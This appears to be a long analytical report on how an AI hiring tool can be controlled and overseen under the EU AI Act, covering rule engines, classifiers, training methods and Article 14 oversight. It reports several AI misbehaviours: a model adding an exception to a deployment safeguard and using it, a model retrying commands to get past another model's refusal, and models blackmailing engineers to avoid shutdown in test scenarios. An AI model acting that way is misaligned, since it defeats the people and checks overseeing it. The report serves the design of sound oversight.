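An employer that writes its own policy for a classifier needs to know how well the classifier applies policies it wasn't trained on. There seem to be few published figures on this. The clearest is IBM's score of 0.844 for Granite Guardian on requirements written by users. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (March 2026) describes its test as the first benchmark for judging whether requests to an AI system comply with a written policy. The benchmark draws on applications in the technology industry, which are quite different from rejection letters.

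The employer therefore has to measure accuracy itself. It could ask two experienced recruiters to label 200 old letters, chosen so that 100 break the policy and 100 comply. If the classifier catches 90 of the 100 that break it, its true detection rate for similar letters is plausibly between 83% and 94%. The employer should also count how many of the 100 acceptable letters the classifier stops. Both figures apply only to the current wording of the policy.

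The test should also give the classifier all the information it needs to apply the policy. *PolicyGuard* notes that filters for harmful content check what a message contains, whereas whether a message breaks company policy often depends on earlier parts of the conversation.

### Turning policy text into exact rules

A rule engine's errors come from its data and from the rules people write for it. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, tested whether language models could write the rules. Their software splits a policy document into passages, and a model extracts rules from each one into fixed fields, such as whom the rule applies to, its conditions, its exceptions and what it requires. Separate model calls then check the rules for faults and repair them, and the software merges duplicates. For comparison, two people independently extracted rules from a sample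 of passages, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

The software found 55% of the passages that people had identified as containing rules in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which set out the requirements for high-risk systems. It found 76% in the privacy rule of HIPAA, the US health data law, and 75% in Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI. The AI Act sample had only 20 passages, so the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 75%.

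Finding a passage was easier than stating its rule correctly. The fields the software filled in for the AI Act averaged only 0.24 in similarity to the human version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Better models seem to help. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini found 93% of passages and GPT-4o-mini 89%, but even GPT-5-mini's statement of what a rule required scored only 0.54 for similarity. Datla and colleagues' claim that their generated rules closely match strong human work seems too generous for the AI Act, at least if an engine is to enforce the rules without a lawyer's review.

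Much of the Act is also hard to express as exact rules. The software extracted 51 distinct rules from Articles 8 to 15 and judged only a third to be testable, meaning that someone could decide objectively whether a system passes. None could be tested just by giving the system an input and looking at its output. For HIPAA, 86% of the rules were testable. These shares are approximate because a language model made the judgments, but the difference is plausible because the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and no condition in a rule engine can define what that means.

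Merging duplicate rules can also lose information. Article 10(5) of the Act allows providers to use sensitive personal data to detect bias under certain conditions. The software extracted one rule requiring the provider to verify that other data would not be enough, and another requiring its records to state why the sensitive data were necessary. It merged the two, and Datla and colleagues treat them as a single obligation. A lawyer could reasonably object that the provider must make the check before using the data and keep the record afterwards. An engine using the merged rule might accept the record as proof of the check.

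Results are better when people decide what each vague term means. In *Governance-as-Code*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Paul and Nandy (2026) turned Articles 8 to 15 into 43 criteria for Open Policy Agent, a widely used rule engine. They tested the criteria on two company systems. One was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day. The other generated 3,500 pieces of content a day and had only transparency duties. Experts who audited the systems by hand had made 12 findings, three of them serious enough to trigger penalties. The automated criteria reproduced all 12, with 18 hours of work instead of 72.

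These figures come from the developers themselves and cover two deployments. The developers measured the criteria against the manual audit, so a fault that the auditors missed wouldn't count against the software. The workshop slides don't include the number of false alarms. Still, the result supports the view that software can repeat much of an expert's checking once people have made the expert's judgments explicit.

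One of their thresholds shows what such a judgment looks like. Before deployment, a system's score for robustness must reach

*τ*(deploy) = max(*τ*(floor), *τ*(baseline) − *δ*)

where *τ*(floor) is a fixed minimum, *τ*(baseline) is a reference score and *δ* is the drop that the company will tolerate. With a floor of 0.90, a baseline of 0.97 and a tolerance of 0.02, the system needs 0.95. The engine will apply 0.95 without fail, but the Act doesn't contain any of these numbers. Paul and Nandy record where each one came from so that others can challenge it. The six-month threshold in the career-gap rule needs the same treatment, since an applicant with a gap of five months may face the same prejudice and gets no protection from it.

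Exact execution also requires that the model can't change or bypass the rule. In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra encountered a safeguard that allowed only the main version of the code to go live. It added an exception to the deployment script and then tried to use that exception. Such events were rare, with 34 serious flags of all kinds in 54,218 tasks.

OpenAI also tested what models do after a second model refuses an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured setup. Astra made no such attempt. An approval gate on the hiring tool could fail in the same way if the tool could edit the gate's settings.

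### What a second check adds

No form of rule is perfect, so vendors often combine them. Suppose the hiring tool assesses 10,000 applicants and the model follows the career-gap rule 98% of the time, about as often as the best model in McCauley and colleagues' tests followed its system prompt. The model then breaks the rule 200 times. A classifier that catches 90% of breaches would find 180 of these and miss 20, so the combined system would comply in 99.8% of cases.

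Those percentages overstate how well the model follows the rule, because only applicants with career gaps need it. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have a gap, all 200 breaches are among them. The model then follows the rule for only 80% of the people it is meant to protect, and the classifier raises this to 98%.

The calculation also assumes that the classifier is as good at catching this model's breaches as it was on the examples the employer tested it with. It may not be, if the two models share a blind spot like the one in the example of 1,000 rejections. Both might accept "has lost touch with current practice" as a neutral reason for rejecting Marta. If *s* is the share of breaches that the classifier always misses, and it catches 90% of the others, the number that get through is

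200 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1)

The last column of the table adds another classifier with the same blind spot, which catches 90% of whatever else is left.

| Breaches in the shared blind spot | Missed with one classifier | Missed with two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 |
| A quarter | 65 | about 52 |
| Half | 110 | 101 |
| All | 200 | 200 |

If half the breaches are in the blind spot, the second classifier doubles the amount of checking and catches nine more breaches. The rule engine would catch more because it checks the dates in the CV and ignores the model's reasons. If the software has recorded the gap correctly for 95% of the 200 applicants, the engine holds 190 of their letters, however the model worded them. It also holds letters to people with gaps whom the model treated fairly.

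False alarms add to the recruiter's work. If the classifier wrongly stops 5% of the 9,800 letters that comply, she has to read 490 compliant letters as well as the 180 real breaches, so only about one in four of the letters she reads is a breach. If half the breaches are in the blind spot, the proportion falls to fewer than one in six.

The employer can check for a shared blind spot by reviewing a random sample of the letters that the classifier let through. A sample of 500 should contain about one breach if there is no shared blind spot, and about six if half the breaches fall in one. To recognise a breach, the reviewer needs each applicant's rank with and without the dates on the CV.

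## What does training the model add, and which faults need it?

The training that taught the hiring tool's model to follow instructions also shaped what it does when no rule applies, including how it weighs Marta's four years at home. If a written rule doesn't correct that weighting, the vendor can fine-tune the model or switch to a different one. Both options are slower and less predictable than editing a rule, so the vendor needs to know which faults require them.

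### How training puts behaviour into the weights

Training on human preferences is a long-established way to make a model behave as its developer intends. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained software to do tasks such as moving a simulated robot. People repeatedly chose the better of two short clips of the software's behavior, and it learned from their choices. OpenAI used the method to train its 2022 InstructGPT models to follow instructions. People ranked a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then adjusted the main model's weights so that the reward model scored its answers higher.

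A reward model typically gives each answer a score, *r*, and estimates the probability that a person would prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a one-point lead means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. The scores don't record why people preferred an answer. If the people who compared assessments of accountants tended to choose the ones that criticised long career breaks, the main model would learn to criticise long career breaks too, even though nobody had written a rule against them.

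In another method, Constitutional AI, a model judges answers by written principles. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in 2022. *Self-CTRL* (2026) points out that such methods train on a model's judgements instead of labels from people. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the company uses it to generate training data in the form of example conversations, rankings of answers and guidance for particular scenarios. The new constitution gives reasons for its principles, whereas earlier versions listed separate rules. Azar notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that it still contains some absolute bans, such as on helping to make biological weapons.

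Developers can also train a model to reason about a written specification before it answers. OpenAI described this method in 2024 and called it deliberative alignment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) combines it with a constitution in three steps:

1. A model writes documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings, and the researchers fine-tune on these documents.
2. A model answers questions to which one of the rules applies, with the constitution in its instructions. The researchers discard answers and reasoning that are inconsistent with the constitution. They train on the rest, but leave the constitution out of the instructions.
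3. Another model checks new answers against the constitution, and its verdicts serve as rewards. Training then makes answers that earn high rewards more likely.

The second step moves a rule from the prompt into the weights. If *p* is a prompt without the rule and *p*⁺ is the same prompt with it, the researchers are looking for new weights, *w*′, such that

*f*(*w*′, *p*, *c*) ≈ *f*(*w*, *p*⁺, *c*)

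The hiring vendor could do this with the career-gap rule, and the tool would then tend to apply the rule even when an employer left it out of the prompt. But the training examples come from a model working from the written rule. If that model changed only the reasons it gave and still ranked Marta 212th, the retrained model would do the same unless the vendor filtered out those examples.

### Cases that no rule foresaw

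The career-gap rule covers periods of at least six months without paid work. Suppose another applicant worked one day a week for four years while she cared for her father. Her CV shows no gap, so the rule engine lets her rejection through, although the model may have marked her down for much the same reason as it did Marta. A model with a trained disposition to judge applicants by what the job requires might treat her fairly without a rule. A disposition is a tendency that affects behaviour across many situations, including ones nobody listed in advance.

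OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar point about the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. It compares the Spec to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case. OpenAI expects that as systems become more autonomous, their reliability will depend increasingly on dispositions such as communicating uncertainty well and avoiding bad surprises.

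Some of the evidence that training can produce such dispositions comes from work on blackmail, a more dramatic fault. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe fictional test scenarios in which AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter post, also called *Teaching Claude Why*, says that training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve the model's results on a separate assessment. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced misconduct to less than a third of its previous level, although these texts were unrelated to the test scenarios. Anthropic also found that teaching the model to explain why an action was right often worked better than only showing it good behaviour.

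A developer ran these tests on its own models, and they don't measure fairness to job applicants. But they suggest that if the hiring vendor fine-tunes the model only on pairs of CVs that differ by a career gap, the model may pass a test made of such pairs and still mark down the woman who worked one day a week.

Training can also generalize in ways nobody intended. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) reports that two models can adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they were first trained on documents about different specifications. A vendor that fine-tunes another company's model therefore can't predict the result from its own fine-tuning examples alone.

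OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the text, it may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic also says that Claude's outputs may not always match its constitution.

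### Why nobody can edit a disposition like a rule

Changing the published text of OpenAI's Model Spec does not change a model that is already in use. The Spec looks like part of a policy layer because anyone can read it and OpenAI can change a sentence in minutes, but OpenAI describes it as a target for behaviour and writes it mainly for people. To change a model's disposition, the developer has to alter the training examples or rewards, train the model again and test the result.

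An engineer can't correct how a model treats career gaps by editing a single entry in its weights, because each behaviour depends on a great many weights, and each of those weights also affects other behaviours. Developers can ask a model to describe the rules it follows, but its description may be wrong. *Self-CTRL* trains models to make their behaviour more consistent with their written explanations of it, and vice versa. Consistency also improved on categories of request left out of the training. Such explanations could help an overseer understand a model, but editing one wouldn't change how the model behaves.

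Researchers can sometimes roughly locate a change inside a model. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. In the smallest model they tested, the differences were concentrated in the last three layers. When they copied the internal values of one of these layers from the original model into the fine-tuned one as it ran, the fine-tuned model recovered part of the behaviour it had lost. In a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, they traced a similar change to a middle layer.

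This kind of analysis needs access to a model's internal values, which an employer usually lacks. The results also don't transfer easily between models, because even closely related ones can produce the same change in behaviour through different internal mechanisms. A recruiter can't use the results as she would use a readable rule.

### Side effects of retraining

Ciaperoni and colleagues studied how fine-tuning affects advice to seek urgent medical care. In an invented example from their paper, a chatbot correctly recommends immediate help 85% of the time at first, 90% after fine-tuning and 20% after a further change to the prompt. The drop follows the prompt change, so the example is not evidence of what retraining does.

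They also ran an experiment with 93 descriptions of urgent medical situations. A small model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of them. After the researchers fine-tuned it on deliberately wrong medical advice, the rate fell by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A drop at the upper end would mean the model never recommended urgent care. A second copy, fine-tuned the same way on correct advice, showed no significant change.

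The harm therefore seems to have come from the wrong advice, not from fine-tuning itself. The experiment shows that a vendor has to check its training examples closely, but it doesn't show that careful retraining is dangerous. An employer that trained the tool on ten years of its own hiring decisions could unknowingly teach it the prejudice against career breaks that the employer was trying to remove.

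The hiring vendor could use the same comparison. It would fine-tune one copy of the model on examples of fair treatment of career gaps, and another on the same number of unrelated hiring examples. If both copies ranked applicants with disabilities lower than the original model did, the examples about career gaps would probably not be the cause.

Changing a prompt can also have side effects. In another of Ciaperoni and colleagues' tests, a model received ten examples of step-by-step answers about tasks such as debugging code and planning projects. None concerned medicine, but the model's medical answers then contained an average of 0.49 more cautionary phrases each. An employer that edits its career-gap rule should therefore test more than how the model treats career gaps. Undoing retraining is still more disruptive than restoring an old prompt, because the vendor must return to the old weights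 and give up any other improvements in the new version.

### When the same training gives different results

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce models of very different quality, because chance affects details such as the order of the examples. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) use the word "recipe" for everything that stays fixed between runs, including the starting model, the data and the settings. They ran each of 36 recipes 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. Each run trained a model to detect invented information in answers to questions, and the researchers required a score of at least 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50.

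One recipe had an average score of 0.884, well above the requirement, but 12 of its 59 runs fell below the requirement. Most of the other runs scored about 0.97, so the recipe almost never produced a model that scored near the average. Of the 27 recipes with an average above 0.70, 15 failed in more than 10% of their runs.

New data made failures more common. A recipe that never failed in 59 runs on the original task failed in 20 of 29 runs when the researchers applied it to dialogue. A different recipe, with longer training and smaller adjustments to the weights, reduced failures from 21% to 2% of runs for one larger model, Mistral-7B.

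These experiments trained detectors, so we can't use their failure rates to estimate how often training on a constitution fails, but relying on an average is a problem there too. A vendor that trains one model for all its customers can test that model and discard it if it's bad, but a vendor that fine-tunes a separate model for each employer has to test every model or know how often its training recipe fails. To be 90% confident that the recipe fails no more than one time in ten, the vendor would need at least 22 runs without a failure, because 0.9²² is just under 0.10.

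The test also has to measure the right thing. A failed detector may flag nothing, just as a working one does when nothing is wrong. Choi and colleagues also cite research in which models with similar overall accuracy differed in how their errors were spread across demographic groups. So the hiring vendor has to recheck the results for each group after retraining, even if the average score hasn't changed.

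### Controls inside and outside the model

Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can weaken safeguards that the vendor trained into it earlier. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) asks which controls would survive if someone fine-tuned a model to evade them. The answer depends mainly on where the control is located.

| Location of the control | Example in the hiring tool | Effect of later fine-tuning |
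|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | A trained disposition to ignore career gaps | Fine-tuning can remove the control |
| The software that runs the model | A rule engine or an approval gate | The control can survive, unless the person doing the fine-tuning also controls this software |
| The provider's platform | A separate classifier, or the power to suspend an account | The control can survive, unless that person also controls the platform |

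Ansari rates 20 kinds of control against different adversaries. Filters on a model's output are rated inadequate against a fine-tuner of medium capability, and permission rules for agents are rated inadequate against a highly capable fine-tuner. These ratings may seem to contradict the table because Ansari deliberately scores each kind of control by its weakest part, which is usually the part that depends on the model. A reader who gives credit for the parts outside the model would rate some of these controls higher.

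The ratings are judgements based on suppliers' documents and published research, and Ansari did not test the controls. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and agreed on five. The basic distinction still seems sound, because changing the weights doesn't change the code of a separate rule engine. A classifier outside the model is less secure, since a fine-tuned model may phrase a discriminatory reason in a way the classifier misses.

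Outside controls have the opposite weakness. A company that runs the model on its own computers can switch off the filters around it, and if a vendor reuses the model in another product, the career-gap rule doesn't come with it unless someone copies it. A trained disposition is in the weights, so it stays with the model in both cases. The hiring vendor therefore has reason to use both an approval gate to stop wrongful letters and a trained disposition to make them rarer.

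### A ranking that lacks information

Suppose an employer has 20 jobs to fill and two groups of applicants, A and B. Each group has 50 applicants, of whom 20 are qualified. In group A, the model ranks all the qualified applicants above the unqualified ones. It cannot distinguish qualified from unqualified applicants in group B, so it orders that group at random, and it gives everyone in group B a lower score than anyone in group A.

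If the employer hires the 20 people with the highest scores, all of them come from group A and all are qualified. An employer that checked only the quality of its new staff would find nothing wrong, although no one from group B had a chance of being hired.

The employer then adds a rule that takes the ten highest-ranked people from each group. (EU equality law restricts such quotas, so a real employer would need legal advice first.) All ten people from group A are qualified. The ten from group B are in effect a random draw from a group in which 40% are qualified, so the expected number of qualified hires is

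10 + 10 × (20 / 50) = 14

The rule gives both groups the same selection rate of 20%, but qualified applicants still have unequal chances. Ten of the 20 qualified applicants in group A get a job (50%), compared with an expected four of 20 in group B (20%). An overseer who compared only the selection rates would conclude that the employer had solved the problem.

Under the same rule, a correct ranking of both groups would have yielded 20 qualified hires, six more than the model's ranking did. The shortfall arises because the model's ranking of group B lacks the information needed to identify qualified candidates. Adjusting the quota can't make up for this, because every place the rule gives to group B is filled at random.

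A person can supply some of the missing information. Suppose the rule instead sends all 50 applications from group B to a recruiter, who judges 80% of the qualified and 80% of the unqualified applicants correctly. She approves 16 qualified and six unqualified applicants. If the employer picks ten of these 22 at random, about seven are qualified, for a total of about 17. The rule now works better because it uses the recruiter's judgement, but she has to read 50 applications.

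If the model instead ranked group B correctly but subtracted the same number of points from everyone in it, taking the top ten from each group would produce 20 qualified hires without retraining. Group B's low scores look much the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the vendor has to check the model's ranking within group B against applicants whose qualifications the vendor already knows.

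### Sorting the faults

A rule can fix a fault if the system has the information it needs but uses it wrongly. It can contain a fault if software can recognise the affected cases and hold them back or send them to a person. If neither is possible, or if too many cases would need a person, the system needs a changed or different model.

| Fault in the hiring tool | What a rule can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
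| It sends rejections before anyone has read them | Cure it | An approval gate controls the sending |
| It scores a whole group too low but ranks people correctly within it | Cure it | The correct order is already in the output |
| It doesn't know what a foreign diploma is worth | Cure it, if the model uses the facts it receives | The vendor can add a list of equivalent diplomas to the prompt |
| It ranks one recognisable group at random | Contain it | A recruiter can assess that group herself |
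| It sometimes ignores the career-gap rule | Contain it | The engine can hold letters to people with gaps |
| It misreads most CVs in one language | Contain it while there are few such CVs; otherwise change the model | Recruiters can't read them all |
| It marks people down for reasons that no check can recognise | Neither; change the model | Software can't tell which cases to hold |
| Its weights contain personal data that it should never have learned | At most, block some outputs; change the model | The data stay in the weights |

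The same complaint can belong in different rows, so the vendor has to test before it decides. For Marta, the vendor could first use software to remove the dates from every CV. If her rank rises and the tool still ranks applicants well by the job's requirements, this rule may fix the fault. If the tool can no longer tell which applicants have the recent experience the job requires, the rule has removed information the employer needs. If the model infers the gap from other details and still ranks her low, the vendor can send such applications to a recruiter or try another model.

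Changing the model may not help either. If group B's CVs contain nothing that separates qualified applicants from unqualified ones, training can't teach the model to rank them. The employer would have to collect better information, such as a work sample from every applicant.

### Articles 10 and 15

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take suitable measures against them. If the model ranks members of group B at random because it learned from too few examples from that group, a quota does not make the training data more representative.

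The hiring vendor did no training of its own, so it is less clear how far Article 10 makes it responsible for the data another company used to train a general-purpose model. Punzi and colleagues found that the vendor may not be able to see this evidence. But the vendor chooses its own test data, and a test set with 95 applicants from group A and five from group B could hide the fault almost completely. The vendor therefore can't avoid the issue by blaming the model's developer.

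Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifetime. This requirement applies to the whole system, so a vendor can count the effect of rules and filters, and doesn't have to retrain the model if those are enough. In the example, 70% of the people hired under the quota are qualified, but the rate is 100% in group A and 40% in group B. A vendor that reported only the average would hide the fault in group B, which Article 15 gives it reason to fix.

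The Act doesn't set a minimum percentage, but 40% would be hard to defend as appropriate for group B when the same tool achieves 100% for group A and a random draw would also produce 40%. Sending group B's applications to recruiters may be acceptable temporarily. But because Article 9(5) puts safer design first, the vendor can't rely on recruiters indefinitely if an available model would rank both groups well.

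The requirement for consistent performance also applies after the vendor changes the model. A retrained version may rank group B more accurately and another group less accurately, so the vendor needs new accuracy figures for each group before replacing the old version.

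## Does writing and editing rules count as human oversight?

A rule that makes the hiring tool's ranking fairer may help the vendor meet Article 15, but Article 14 asks whether people can oversee the tool. Supporters of editable rules can argue in four steps that it does both:

1. Article 14 sets requirements for the AI system, which includes the policy layer. It does not require anyone to change the weights.
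2. Article 14(3) accepts measures that the provider builds in and measures that the deployer carries out.
3. Rules that people can read and edit give them understanding of the system and power over it.
4. People with that understanding and power can oversee the system, so editable rules can provide human oversight.

### What the wording of Article 14 allows

The text of Article 14 supports the claim that the article concerns the system. It never mentions weights or retraining, and Sun and colleagues' definition of a system includes system prompts and rule engines. But the claim doesn't show that rules are enough for human oversight. It also implies that a vendor whose ranking nobody can oversee can't excuse itself by pointing to weights that another company trained.

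Article 14(3) determines who may carry out an oversight measure, but it doesn't make every control human oversight. If a rule engine removes dates of birth from CVs for years and nobody checks the results, the rule may well reduce age discrimination and could count as a risk measure under Article 9(5), but it isn't human oversight because no person is overseeing the system.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce a system's risks sufficiently. People monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The interventions it lists range from correcting one output to redesigning or retraining the system, so editing a rule can qualify as oversight.

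On this definition, oversight is what people do with the rules. An employer that writes the career-gap rule in January and never checks its effects has only configured its tool. If the HR manager compares rejection rates every month and revises the rule when the rates look wrong, she is monitoring and intervening.

### Reading a rule and knowing its effect

The claim that editable rules give people understanding is harder to defend. A recruiter can read the rule "do not lower an applicant's rank because of a career gap" without learning whether the model follows it. The rule may even do harm if it reassures her so much that she stops checking.

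This objection is weaker for a rule engine or an approval gate, because the conditions determine what the software does with a letter once it has the data. For a system prompt rule or a classifier's policy, people also need test results. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a criterion from philosophical work on human control that helps interpret those results. A system "tracks" a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behaviour.

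The vendor can apply this criterion to its pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap. Suppose the gap lowers an applicant's rank by 60 places on average without the rule and by 55 with it. The rule then has little effect on the ranking, however clear its wording. If the rule reduces the drop to three places, it works well on these CVs. The vendor should give the recruiter these results, because point (a) of Article 14(4) concerns her understanding of the system.

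Supporters might reply that a manager who gives an employee written instructions can't be sure of their effect either. But Baum and colleagues point out that an employee brings professional training and knowledge of the organisation, and that the manager can ask whether she sees why an instruction matters. A model can also answer that question well, but its answer doesn't guarantee how it will rank the next CV.

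### A general rule and a particular applicant

Article 14(4)(d) concerns "any particular situation", and a person who writes a general rule on career gaps hasn't decided whether the tool was wrong about Marta.

An approval gate partly answers this objection because it uses a general rule to prompt a person to decide an individual case. The rule engine holds Marta's letter, and the recruiter can then disregard the ranking. But the applicant who worked one day a week has no gap on her CV, so no rule holds her letter. The recruiter therefore needs an override that works for any applicant, including those no rule flags.

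An employer could also write a rule for one applicant, such as "move application 212 to the shortlist". If ordinary software carries it out before the rejection letter is sent, the rule is really an override and has the effect that point (d) requires. If the rule is only added to the system prompt, the outcome still depends on the model.

Supporters can reasonably argue that a better rule can help every applicant with a career gap, whereas a recruiter who moves Marta up the list helps only her. Under point (a), overseers must be able to address anomalies as well as detect them, and changing a rule is often the most practical way to address a recurring fault. Individual overrides and general rules therefore serve different parts of Article 14(4), and an employer can't replace one with the other.

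### When the overseer cannot edit the rules

The abilities in Article 14(4) belong to the people who oversee the system. Editable rules give the recruiter on duty no extra power if only the vendor or the HR manager can edit them.

That doesn't necessarily breach Article 14, which doesn't list rule editing among the abilities. The employer can also assign oversight to several people with different powers. Gaube and colleagues give an example of software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these can lower their scores. The hiring manager can ignore the score and assess an applicant herself. A compliance officer can stop the evaluation module, as can a technician who monitors results across groups.

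Gaube and colleagues documented these roles and found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. Delay is another risk. Suppose the recruiter notices on Friday evening that the tool is rejecting everyone with a Polish diploma, and the only person who may edit the rules returns on Monday. Unless the recruiter can stop the rejection letters herself, the employer's right to edit the rules won't protect applicants until Monday.

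Being able to edit rules isn't enough to make someone an overseer. A vendor's engineer who shortens a system prompt to save money is doing maintenance. The HR manager has a better claim to be an overseer if her employer has assigned her that role and she has the competence, authority and information to judge what her edits do.

### Controls outside the model

Recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for constraints that the system cannot override, and a rule that the model interprets does not meet this standard. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that a rule which holds only if the agent cooperates describes intended behaviour but does not constrain actual behaviour. They advise writing rules on the assumption that the agent, or an outside attacker, may try to break them.

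The vendor can meet this objection by enforcing the most important rules outside the model, with a rule engine or an approval gate. When the recruiter presses the stop button, ordinary software should likewise withdraw the tool's access to the mail server, because the model may not follow a message telling it to stop.

Baum and colleagues call such measures external containment. In their view, written rules are only a statement of intent unless a mechanism makes the agent respond to them.

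Only some rules need this protection. An applicant may lose a job if the model ignores the career-gap rule, but she only gets an unfriendly letter if it ignores an instruction to write in a friendly tone. External controls can only stop or delay the letter, not make the ranking fair, so the recruiter still needs a way to recognise an unfair ranking.

### The five abilities and the four forms of rule

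The table rates how far each form of rule, on its own, gives the recruiter the abilities in Article 14(4). It assumes that every letter must pass through the engine and the gate, and that she can operate both. The ratings are judgements about the hiring tool and could differ for another system.

| Ability | System prompt rule | Policy-reading classifier | Rule engine | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
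| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Partly: she can read the instruction, but not its effect | Partly: its verdicts can reveal patterns, but it may share the model's blind spots | Partly: its log covers every letter, but not why the model ranked someone low | Partly: she sees individual cases, but can miss a pattern across them |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Hardly: it instructs the model and does little for her own awareness | Partly: a verdict that contradicts the ranking can make her look again, but she may over-rely on the classifier too | Partly: it can hide the rank until she has recorded her own view | Hardly: it makes her pause, but she can approve by habit |
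| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Partly: it can require reasons, but these may not reflect how the ranking came about | Partly: it can flag a suspect reason, but doesn't explain the score | Partly: it can attach a fixed note, such as "0.71 is not a probability" | Partly: it can show the relevant evidence, if the vendor designs the screen well |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output | No: it is general, and the model may ignore it | No: it gives a verdict but can't hold a letter | Partly: it holds only the letters that match its conditions | Mostly: she can refuse any letter it holds, but needs another function to reverse one already sent |
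| (e) Intervene or stop the system | No: the model may not obey an instruction to stop | No: it can raise an alarm, but other software has to act | Yes: one setting can block every action and keep the queue | Partly: no letter leaves without approval, but the tool keeps ranking |

No form gives the recruiter all five abilities. The engine and the gate help her most when she needs to control an outcome, and the vendor can combine them with a separate override for letters that no rule holds. Automation bias is harder to address with rules because it concerns the recruiter's own judgement. The best the engine can do is change the order in which she sees information, and the vendor would still have to test whether that helps.

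### Agents that act faster than people can review

The table applies only if the recruiter has time to look at the cases that reach her. An AI agent may take too many steps for her to check. Suppose the hiring tool takes 12 steps for each of 240 applicants, from opening the CV to sending a letter, or 2,880 steps in total. Checking each step for 30 seconds would take the recruiter 24 hours, and the employer would have little reason to use an agent.

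People who review only the overall results may notice a problem too late. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages email and appointments for the head of a research group. Each refusal of a meeting has a reasonable ground, such as a full slot. Over a week, however, most declined requests come from students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The group leader would reject this pattern but could not detect it from any single refusal.

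Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory" oversight for such agents. Before the agent starts, the person who delegates the work writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the conditions under which the agent may act. Baum and colleagues call this person the principal. An agenda has four kinds of content, which for the hiring tool might look like this:

- *Purposes.* Find qualified accountants, and put fair treatment before speed.
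- *Authorisation boundaries.* Read CVs and draft letters, but don't search for applicants on social media.
- *Considerations.* Time spent caring for relatives says little about someone's ability to do the job.
- *Escalation triggers.* Ask a person about any gap of six months or more, any unreadable CV, and any sudden change in who gets rejected.

The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, the principal inspects what it did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda for the next round. Baum and colleagues base this on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated machines, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Since monitoring every action of a fast agent is impractical, the supervisor has to do more of the work before and after the agent acts. She still intervenes while it is working if something triggers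 an escalation.

This works only if the software meets three conditions. It must be able to represent the agenda as reasons that allow for exceptions (articulability). People must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda without reading a million entries (inspectability). Revisions must take effect reliably and soon enough for the next inspection to show their results (modifiability). Baum and colleagues say the process can't work if every revision requires full retraining, which is a strong point in favour of editable rules.

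Articulability is a harder condition for such rules to meet. Baum and colleagues say that a mechanism fails it if it reduces reasons to a closed list of rules, even if it decides each case correctly. The engine's six-month threshold does this, so the engine can't apply the reason behind the rule to the applicant who worked one day a week. A system prompt or a classifier's policy can state that reason, but the model may misapply it. The employer therefore needs both text that states the reasons and an engine that enforces the firm limits.

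### Whether anticipatory oversight fits Article 14

Baum and Laux had left open whether setting limits in advance counts as oversight. The newer paper, which both co-wrote, argues that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 on first examination. It links inspectability to point (a) of Article 14(4), articulability to point (c), and modifiability together with containment to points (d) and (e). It doesn't link any of its conditions to point (b), on automation bias.

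The link to point (a) is convincing, because an agent's unexpected behaviour may show up only across many actions. The link to point (c) is weaker, because the recruiter could learn from a well-written agenda what the tool should consider and still mistake a similarity score for a probability. Revising the agenda affects only later work, so most of the power that points (d) and (e) require comes from gates, triggers and stop functions. This fits the paper's position that anticipatory oversight complements intervention during use and doesn't replace it.

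Baum and colleagues are less certain about who is responsible. They assume that the deployer writes the agenda, although Article 14 places its duties on the provider. They argue that the provider must design a system that people can oversee in this way, while the deployer's duties under Article 26 could include writing the agenda. Providers might also supply a default agenda. It is unsettled whether a deployer that writes its own agenda could take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

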